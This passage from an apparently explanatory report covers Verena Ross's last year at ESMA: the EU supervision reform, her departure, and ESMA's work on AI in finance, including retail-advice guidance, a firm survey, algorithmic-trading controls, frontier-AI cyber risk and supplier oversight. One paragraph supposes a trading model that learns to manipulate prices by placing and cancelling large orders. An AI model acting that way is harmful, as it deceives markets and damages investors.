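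Harris called the deal the "biggest move in decades" (The Irish Times, *EU governments agree on long-stalled capital markets reform*, 2026). Albuquerque warned that it would not achieve its aim of reducing fragmentation (El Español, *El Ecofin descafeína la supervisión centralizada de los mercados de capitales*, 2026). A group of firms led by Euronext, which runs exchanges in several EU countries, also criticised the deal and asked for a transition of no more than a year (Srinivasan, *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform*, 2026).

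Mulder's complaint bears most directly on what Ross had asked for. He writes that the Board of Supervisors could still pause most of the executive board's decisions, which leaves the member states holding "the handbrake". He is a lobbyist with a strong view, and he wrongly writes as if the German exemption covered all of Deutsche Börse. But if he is right about the pause, ESMA would not be the unambiguously accountable supervisor that Ross had described in June. The deal would still give it authority over far more important firms than it has ever supervised in the EU.

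None of this is law yet. The member states agreed only the key elements, so the Council still has to finish its text and formally adopt it. Parliament must settle its position and then negotiate a common one with the Council. ECON's vote was tentatively planned for December 2026, according to the briefing *EU Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026).

Parliament may bring the result closer to what Ross wanted. According to PwC Legal's *MISP moves into political negotiation* (2026), Markus Ferber's draft would put all EU clearing houses and securities depositories under ESMA, and a draft by Eero Heinäluoma, a Finnish MEP, would add significant asset managers. But MEPs also tabled more than 1,900 amendments, some of which would give ESMA less power.

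### Her decision to leave

On 10 December 2025, six days after the Commission published the package, ESMA announced that Ross would not seek a second term. It gave no reason and mentioned no next job, saying only that she would remain fully committed until her contract ended on 31 October 2026. She spent most of her last year arguing for powers that her successor would use, which makes it harder to dismiss her campaign as a bid for a bigger job. But after fifteen years at ESMA, she was hardly a neutral judge of what it could do.

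She told the anniversary conference in May that her speech was "not my swan song", and she attended the exchanges' convention two weeks later. The finance ministers reached their deal on the day the Council appointed Comporti. Negotiations with Parliament had not begun when her term ended.

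## What she said about artificial intelligence in financial markets

Most of what ESMA published about AI under Ross gave the institution's position, and some of it did not quote her. She made her own clearest remarks in 2026, when regulators had become worried about AI-assisted hacking. She talked about cyberattacks, dependence on a few technology suppliers, misleading financial advice and investors' heavy exposure to a handful of technology companies. She does not appear to have spoken publicly about people using AI to manipulate markets, many firms trading on similar models, or bias in AI-generated advice.

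### The 2024 statement on AI and retail investors

On 30 May 2024 ESMA issued what it called initial guidance for firms that use AI to serve retail clients. Its announcement did not quote Ross (ESMA, 2024). The guidance, *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (ESMA, 2024), created no new duties but explained how MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, applies when a firm uses AI.

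ESMA relied on existing law because a firm's central duty under MiFID II, to act in the client's best interest, applies whatever tools the firm uses. It also had little choice, because it cannot pass laws and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was not yet in force. The disadvantage is that firms have to work out for themselves what a general duty requires. For example, ESMA wanted them to test AI tools in proportion to the risk but did not say how many mistakes would be too many.

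It was more specific about firms' duties. A firm's management must understand how the firm uses AI and is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or software make them. The firm should check the data going into a tool, test how the tool performs in extreme markets, and keep checking the information the tool gives clients. The firm should also tell clients when they are talking to a chatbot, and keep records of the data, the algorithms, later changes and clients' complaints.

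All this also applies when employees use ChatGPT or similar products on their own, even if senior management doesn't know. That may be the hardest part to comply with, since a firm can't keep records of use it doesn't know about.

Suppose a client tells her bank that she will need her savings in two years to buy a flat and cannot afford to lose much. An adviser pastes her answers into a language model, which suggests a fund that invests in small technology companies, and he recommends it to her. The fund may be good, but it is unsuitable for her because she would have no time to wait for it to recover after a bad year.

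MiFID II requires the bank to match its advice to the client's finances, goals and knowledge, and to the risk she can bear. The bank has broken this rule, just as it would have if the adviser had picked the fund himself, and it cannot answer her complaint by blaming the model or the company that built it. Good records would show whether the model had the wrong information or failed to use the right information. Her national regulator would normally take up the case, since ESMA does not directly supervise banks' investment advice.

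An investor who asks a public chatbot for advice at home might have no investment firm to hold responsible. In 2025 ESMA and the national regulators warned that AI tools can give inaccurate or misleading financial advice. Ross (2026) cited that warning at an industry conference in Sydney on 5 March 2026 and said the problem required strong monitoring and possibly intervention. A warning is fairly weak protection because it only helps people who see it and take it seriously.

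### What firms told ESMA

ESMA also tried to find out how much firms were using AI. In the third quarter of 2025, it and some national regulators surveyed banks, fund managers, brokers and other firms, and received 728 responses. ESMA staff presented the results in the webinar *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (4 March 2026).

About 45% of the firms had no AI tool in use or in development. The rest reported 836 uses between them, mostly drafting, summarising, processing data and writing code. About 87% of the uses were purely internal, and only two involved robo-advice (automated investment advice). Firms classed 5% as highly autonomous, meaning the system worked without a human in the loop. ESMA's staff concluded that existing rules for the sector "seem fit for purpose", with more detail where needed.

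That is a reasonable reading of the answers, but the sample was lopsided. More than two-fifths of the responses came from Portugal and Malta, while ten came from Germany and five from Luxembourg, the EU's largest fund centre. Firms may also not know everything their employees do with chatbots.

In ESMA's own breakdown, half of the firms planned to invest more in AI by 2027, 20% planned to keep their investment the same, and 30% did not know. This doesn't support the staff's statement that 70% of firms planned to increase their investment, a figure that The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) also gave.

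### AI in trading

ESMA's main step on AI and market integrity was to publish a briefing on algorithmic trading for national regulators on 26 February 2026. In algorithmic trading, a computer automatically sets at least some details of an order (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026). Many of these programs follow fixed rules and use no AI. ESMA acknowledged that algorithmic trading poses specific risks to market integrity (Bulusu, *ESMA launches guidance on algorithmic trading*, 2026).

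Much of the briefing concerns pre-trade controls, which block faulty orders before they reach the market. ESMA had reviewed these controls in 2024, following a flash crash (a sudden and very steep fall in prices) on Nordic stock markets in 2022. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

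An explanation would matter if, for example, a trading model learned to move a price by placing large orders and cancelling them. That can be illegal manipulation, and a regulator would want to know whether the firm understood what its model was doing. But the briefing is not binding, and the more complex a model is, the harder it is for anyone to explain its decisions honestly.

ESMA (2026) justified the passage on AI by citing the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading, but firms in its survey reported only 13 uses of AI in algorithmic or high-frequency trading. The sample may explain the low count, since only eight firms responded from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest high-speed traders are based.

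Ross said very little on the subject. In April 2026 she said that big market swings naturally lead supervisors to look for suspicious trades, but she was answering questions about possible insider trading, not AI. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, went further in a speech in Frankfurt on 30 September, raising the risk that firms relying on similar AI models could all react in the same way, according to The Brussels Times.

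If many models responded to the same news by selling, they could drive prices down, and the fall could trigger more selling. Pre-trade controls at individual firms would probably not prevent this, because each order might look normal on its own.

### Cyberattacks

In April 2026 the financial industry learned that Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in computer systems. Ross said in an interview published that month that ESMA was closely watching how AI models could speed up cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, *Europe's Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing*, 2026). ESMA had been contacting the firms it supervised to assess their defences.

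Those firms were only a small part of the financial sector, so national regulators had to check most of the others. Ross said that EU and national regulators both needed "to up our game" by learning to judge what financial firms were doing and building the expertise to oversee the firms' most important technology suppliers.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, explained why speed matters. When someone finds a flaw in software, the supplier writes a correction, called a patch, and a bank tests it before installing it, in case it breaks something else. According to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026), if AI uncovered too many serious flaws at once, banks might have to choose between leaving themselves exposed and cutting back on tests, which could cause outages.

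The ESRB rated systemic cyber risk as "severe" in June, up from "elevated" in March, according to CMS's *ESRB*. ESMA and the other two European supervisory authorities backed the warning on 7 July. In ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026), they urged financial firms to adapt their defences and said they were working with national supervisors to clarify what they expected.

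ESMA returned to the subject on 10 September in its half-yearly risk report, the *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026). It found that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, may increase the risk of severe disruption to market infrastructure and amplify weaknesses in the wider system. Many firms depend on the same infrastructure and suppliers, so a failure in either can spread quickly. ESMA proposed better testing, better incident reporting and closer oversight of suppliers.

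The new models did not change ESMA's rating of operational risk in that report, because it was already at the highest level. ESMA also noted that key infrastructure had continued to work well, with clearing houses handling very volatile energy trading without disruption. The report is evidence that ESMA took the threat seriously, but not that AI-assisted attacks had already disrupted European markets.

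### Overseeing technology suppliers

Ross's remark about suppliers referred to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The act requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and report serious incidents. It also lets ESMA and its sister authorities designate a supplier as critical, based on how much the financial system depends on the supplier, whether it supports essential activities and how easily firms could replace it.

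One of the three authorities then leads the oversight of that supplier. It can demand information, investigate, inspect and issue recommendations, and the supplier can face financial penalties in some circumstances. This oversight is weaker than ESMA's direct supervision of rating agencies, which need ESMA's authorisation to operate. Banks and other firms remain responsible for the risks of using the supplier.

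In November 2025 the authorities designated the first 19 critical suppliers for oversight, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). In ESMA's survey, 47% of firms named Microsoft as their main outside provider of AI infrastructure, and 20% named OpenAI, the second most named. Only 8% of the providers that firms named were based in the EU.

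It is unclear how much control DORA gives the authorities over American companies. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list included some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited.

When her interviewers asked in April whether AI providers might join the list, Ross declined to comment. That was probably sensible, since ESMA decides jointly with two other authorities and any hint could have affected the companies concerned. On 2 December, a month after she left, officials at a conference in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, Business Quarter reported. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime. The officials gave no timetable.

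### If the bet on AI fails

Ross also worried about AI as an investment. On 12 June 2026 she told fund managers in Brussels that EU equity funds held 45% of their assets in US shares (Ross, 2026, *Priorities for European asset management*). Technology companies made up a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, compared with 18% of the Euro Stoxx 50, its eurozone counterpart.

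Based on these figures, if a typical fund's American holdings resembled the S&P 500, US technology would make up roughly 15% of the fund. A 40% fall in those shares would cost its investors about 6%, before counting losses on other holdings. That would be unpleasant but hardly a crisis. Ross described a worse, extreme scenario in which a market correction combined with existing weaknesses or new threats, such as frontier AI disrupting market infrastructure.

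In September she warned that investors' optimism was supporting high prices while the economic outlook weakened. "The wider this gap becomes, the greater the risk of an abrupt market correction," she said in ESMA's *Ongoing geopolitical and economic vulnerabilities masked by strong investor optimism* (2026). She told investors to make sure they could withstand a correction but did not predict when it would come.

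Her last warning came just before she left office. On 29 October, tportal's *Svi strahuju od pucanja AI balona, no postoji još jedan scenarij* (2026), a Croatian news report, reported her warning that investors crowding into a few technology giants could significantly damage the economy if the bet on AI did not pay off. She also asked how investors could stay properly diversified when so few companies made up so much of the market. The report seems to draw on an interview she gave elsewhere. The original is hard to trace, so the report's gist is more reliable than its exact wording.

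### What she said in favour of AI

In Sydney, Ross said that AI was producing "efficiency gains for financial markets", and mentioned cybersecurity and dependence on suppliers in the same sentence. Three-quarters of the firms in ESMA's survey cited better data analysis as a benefit, and respondents overall rated cost savings as a stronger reason to invest than higher revenue.

She was more enthusiastic about tokenisation, which means recording shares, bonds or fund units as digital tokens on a shared ledger. In Sydney she said it could be "truly transformative". She made much the same case in a speech in London on 28 May, without mentioning AI (Ross, 2026).

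She said even less about supervisors using AI themselves. In ESMA's newsletter for January and February 2026, she promoted the digital transformation of European supervision and stressed the importance of data, but didn't mention AI. At an ESMA event in Paris in November, after Ross had left, ESMA's executive director, Natasha Cazenave, and her counterpart at the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority discussed their ambitions for AI in supervision and the obstacles they faced, according to Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*.
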